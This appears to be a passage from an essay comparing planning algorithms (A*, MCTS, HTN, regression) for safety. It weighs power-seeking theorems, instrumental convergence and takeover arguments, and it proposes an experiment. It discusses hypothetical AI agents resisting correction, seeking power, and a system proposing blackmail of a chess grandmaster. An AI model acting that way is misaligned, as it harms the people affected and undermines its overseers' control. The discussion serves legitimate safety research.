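The theorem counts rearrangements of a parameter, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling values. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* criticises a different counting argument, about deceptive AI systems, with a parody by Quintin Pope. In the parody, an image generator could draw llamas in its early layers and erase them before producing the requested picture. There are many possible llama pictures, but that is no reason to expect the generator to draw one. By the same reasoning, the number of goals that favour power matters only if we have an independent reason to think a real system might have one of them.

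Turner and Tadepalli's definitions partly allow for this, since researchers can restrict the theorem to plausible parameters, but they would then have to show that enough of the rearrangements are plausible too. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results don't prove people will build power-seeking systems, and they list exceptions, such as a system whose goals match human interests.

Another objection is that the theorems concern too weak a form of power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines both an informal argument from misaligned goals and the theorems of Turner and colleagues, and concludes that neither establishes a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. The power in the theorems can be as limited as staying alive in Pac-Man, where escaping from a ghost doesn't involve taking anything from anyone.

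*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence, but not the whole argument for catastrophe. It formalises three versions of the idea, some stronger than others, and argues that such results are more likely to predict what future agents do if those agents can gain absolute or near-absolute power. On this account, a parcel robot and a system that runs a country's infrastructure could use the same planner but have very different reasons to seek power.

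The length of a task also matters. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a robot that is fetching coffee and has a reason to stay switched on only until the coffee arrives. Goals with a broader scope lead to larger and longer-lasting subgoals.

Trained systems raise a further doubt because, as Turner and Tadepalli note, reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. They speculate that different rewards would probably train different goals into an advanced agent. Turner (2022) nevertheless concludes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that most possible goals conflict with ours, so an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction.

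This doubt applies less to the planners compared here. A* and MCTS take a goal or reward as input and search for ways to achieve it, so nobody has to guess whether training produced a goal. For a language model, the link between the reward and later behaviour is much less certain.

### AlphaGo without its tree search

AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professional Go players, combined MCTS with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Without the tree search, the program can still suggest a move, but AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether it would still be planning.

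Some researchers reserve the word "planning" for processes that can improve a decision without further training. A chess player may see an obvious move, spend ten minutes imagining what could follow, and choose a better one. AlphaGo with tree search can also improve its choice by running more simulations. The network alone gives the same suggestions however long you wait, and its number of layers limits how many steps it can compute in sequence.

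Others count it as planning if something like a simulation inside the network determines the move. Nobody can rule this out just by watching the moves. A larger network with more training might learn such a process because the process helps it win, and designers can add sequential steps by repeating layers.

Later research on other networks supports the second group's point that this can happen. The Sokoban agent had no built-in planner, but it formed routes internally, and these routes improved when researchers made it wait. It therefore came close to meeting the stricter definition too. So removing an explicit search program doesn't guarantee that the remaining network won't search.

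The algorithm does affect what people can adjust. With explicit MCTS, an operator can change the number of simulations the program runs. Raising it after testing can produce plans that nobody saw during the tests, while lowering it reduces the amount of planning. Making a plain network plan better usually takes more training, which gives developers a chance to test it again, but they have no comparable setting for reducing its planning.

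### The case for architecture

The algorithm matters if planners with the same model and goal can carry different risks. Planners differ in what they represent, what people can forbid them to do and what errors they can exploit. For example, forward search stores the broken vase in its states, where a monitor can look for it, while backward search from the goal {delivered} never represents the vase. A partial-order planner can use a violated constraint to find a safer way of doing the same thing. A planner that tests for an exact goal has no learned judgement of success whose errors it could exploit.

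A critic could object that many of these differences come from the algorithms' inputs. People write the HTN methods and train the value function that MCTS uses. If methods and value functions count as part of the goal or the model, then HTN planning and A* are solving different problems, and the comparison is unfair.

The answer depends partly on the definition of architecture. Here, it includes what guides the search, so methods and value functions belong to it. A narrower definition would cover only the direction of the search and the objects searched over. The remaining differences would then be how the planner picks among valid plans, how easily people can check its reasoning, and how easily they can add a safeguard. These differences are smaller, but the way the planner picked among valid plans was enough to determine whether the vase survived in the depth-first searches.

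Judging a planner by its present goal and plan has another weakness. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out that any behaviour will fit some utility function, but that this doesn't show the system works by maximising it. It describes a rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever. If you move the lever six steps away and the rat walks six, it makes sense to say the rat is aiming for the lever. A rat that only repeated its movements would stop after three.

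The same test distinguishes two parcel robots, one that uses regression with the goal {delivered, vase-intact} and one that uses HTN planning with only the corridor method. Both take the corridor every day, and both seem designed to protect the vase. Their plans differ only after the delivery, when the HTN robot goes back to return the key. If someone then moves the vase into the corridor and updates the model, the regression planner sends its robot through the gallery, while the HTN planner still sends its robot down the corridor, where it breaks the vase.

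The goal still matters. Turner's dissertation also describes attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for doing its task but penalizes it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. This made agents cautious even when the other tasks were random. An improved objective like this can help several kinds of planner, whereas a better method library helps only the planners that use it.

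### Are restricted planners safer only because they do less?

A robot that never moves won't break a vase, so a low rate of harm isn't enough to recommend a planner. One could object that the HTN planner is safe for a similar reason. Turner and Tadepalli lend this objection some support. They suspect that many algorithms are impressive because people can redirect them towards different outcomes, and they expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. DQN stayed in the first room only because it couldn't find the way out.

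A fairer comparison uses tasks that all the planners complete. A* and the HTN planner both deliver the parcel, but only A* breaks the vase. The HTN planner also returns the key, so it does more than A* here. However, it takes three extra steps, and someone had to spend time writing its methods. The objection is right on other tasks. If the corridor is blocked, A* still delivers the parcel, while the HTN planner stops without delivering it.

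Restrictions also vary in how much they rule out. Of the 35 short plans, the two HTN methods allow only one, while the constraint dont-disturb(vase-intact) allows eight. The constraint also still applies when someone adds a new task.

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo tested Wentworth's argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging in difficulty from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet chess programs beat grandmasters without acquiring resources or harming anyone. Ngo therefore asked what makes curing cancer so different from chess.

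Several replies pointed out that the chess program considers only positions on a board, a space that people can describe completely. One commenter imagined a system that also has information about people. If asked for the plan most likely to win, it might tell its user to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, as a hint that his affair has been discovered.

This example supports restrictions, but it isn't evidence for one search method over another. A* and MCTS would both be harmless if their model contained only the rules of chess, and both might find the Madrid plan if it also included the grandmaster's private life. An HTN planner with the larger model still couldn't use it for blackmail if none of its methods included that step.

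People still disagree about how much restricted systems can achieve. Ngo hoped that the first AI systems to do groundbreaking science would be much better at science than at taking over the world, though he didn't expect them to be narrow by current standards. Another commenter argued that a company can't beat established competitors without a system able to outwit people, and that such a system is close to being able to outwit people in general. But he or she admitted that nobody knows how difficult a task must be before this becomes a problem.

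Restricted planners also have to compete with less restricted ones. Turner warns that if one laboratory decides not to deploy a system with questionable safety, the next may choose differently. Buyers may prefer a robot that can handle blocked corridors to one that reports failure, even if the second is less likely to break vases.

### An experiment that would test the claim

To measure the effect of architecture directly, researchers would have to change only the planner and count the harm. Several studies discussed earlier come close but change or measure something else. Klassen and colleagues changed the objective, not the planner. Zhang and colleagues compared language models, which differ in the knowledge they encode about knives and children as well as in how they plan. Chan and colleagues changed only the guidance and made many trips across the road network fail, but this harmed the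 car's own goal, not something the goal left out.

A fuller experiment could work like this:

1. One group of people writes planning problems and goals. A second group, without seeing any plans, lists the harms that the goals fail to mention.
2. Every planner gets the same actions and initial states. Regression and forward search get the written goal, and MCTS gets an exact simulator and a reward for reaching that goal.
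3. Several people write HTN methods for each problem without seeing the list of harms.
4. Each planner runs many times with the same computing time and a shuffled order of actions, so that no planner benefits from a lucky order.
5. The researchers compare harms only on problems that all the planners solved, and they compare plans of similar length.
6. They repeat the test after revealing one harm, and record how much work it takes to make each planner avoid it.
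7. They repeat it again with a deliberate error in the model.

If the planners caused about the same harm in step 5, the argument that architecture doesn't matter would be much stronger, at least for the choice of plan. Steps 6 and 7 could still show differences in how easily people can correct a planner and how often it uses a false shortcut.

The HTN results would need particular care, because people write the methods that the planner uses. If the amount of harm varied more from one method writer to another than between HTN planning and the other approaches, safe plans would be due mainly to the writers rather than the algorithm.
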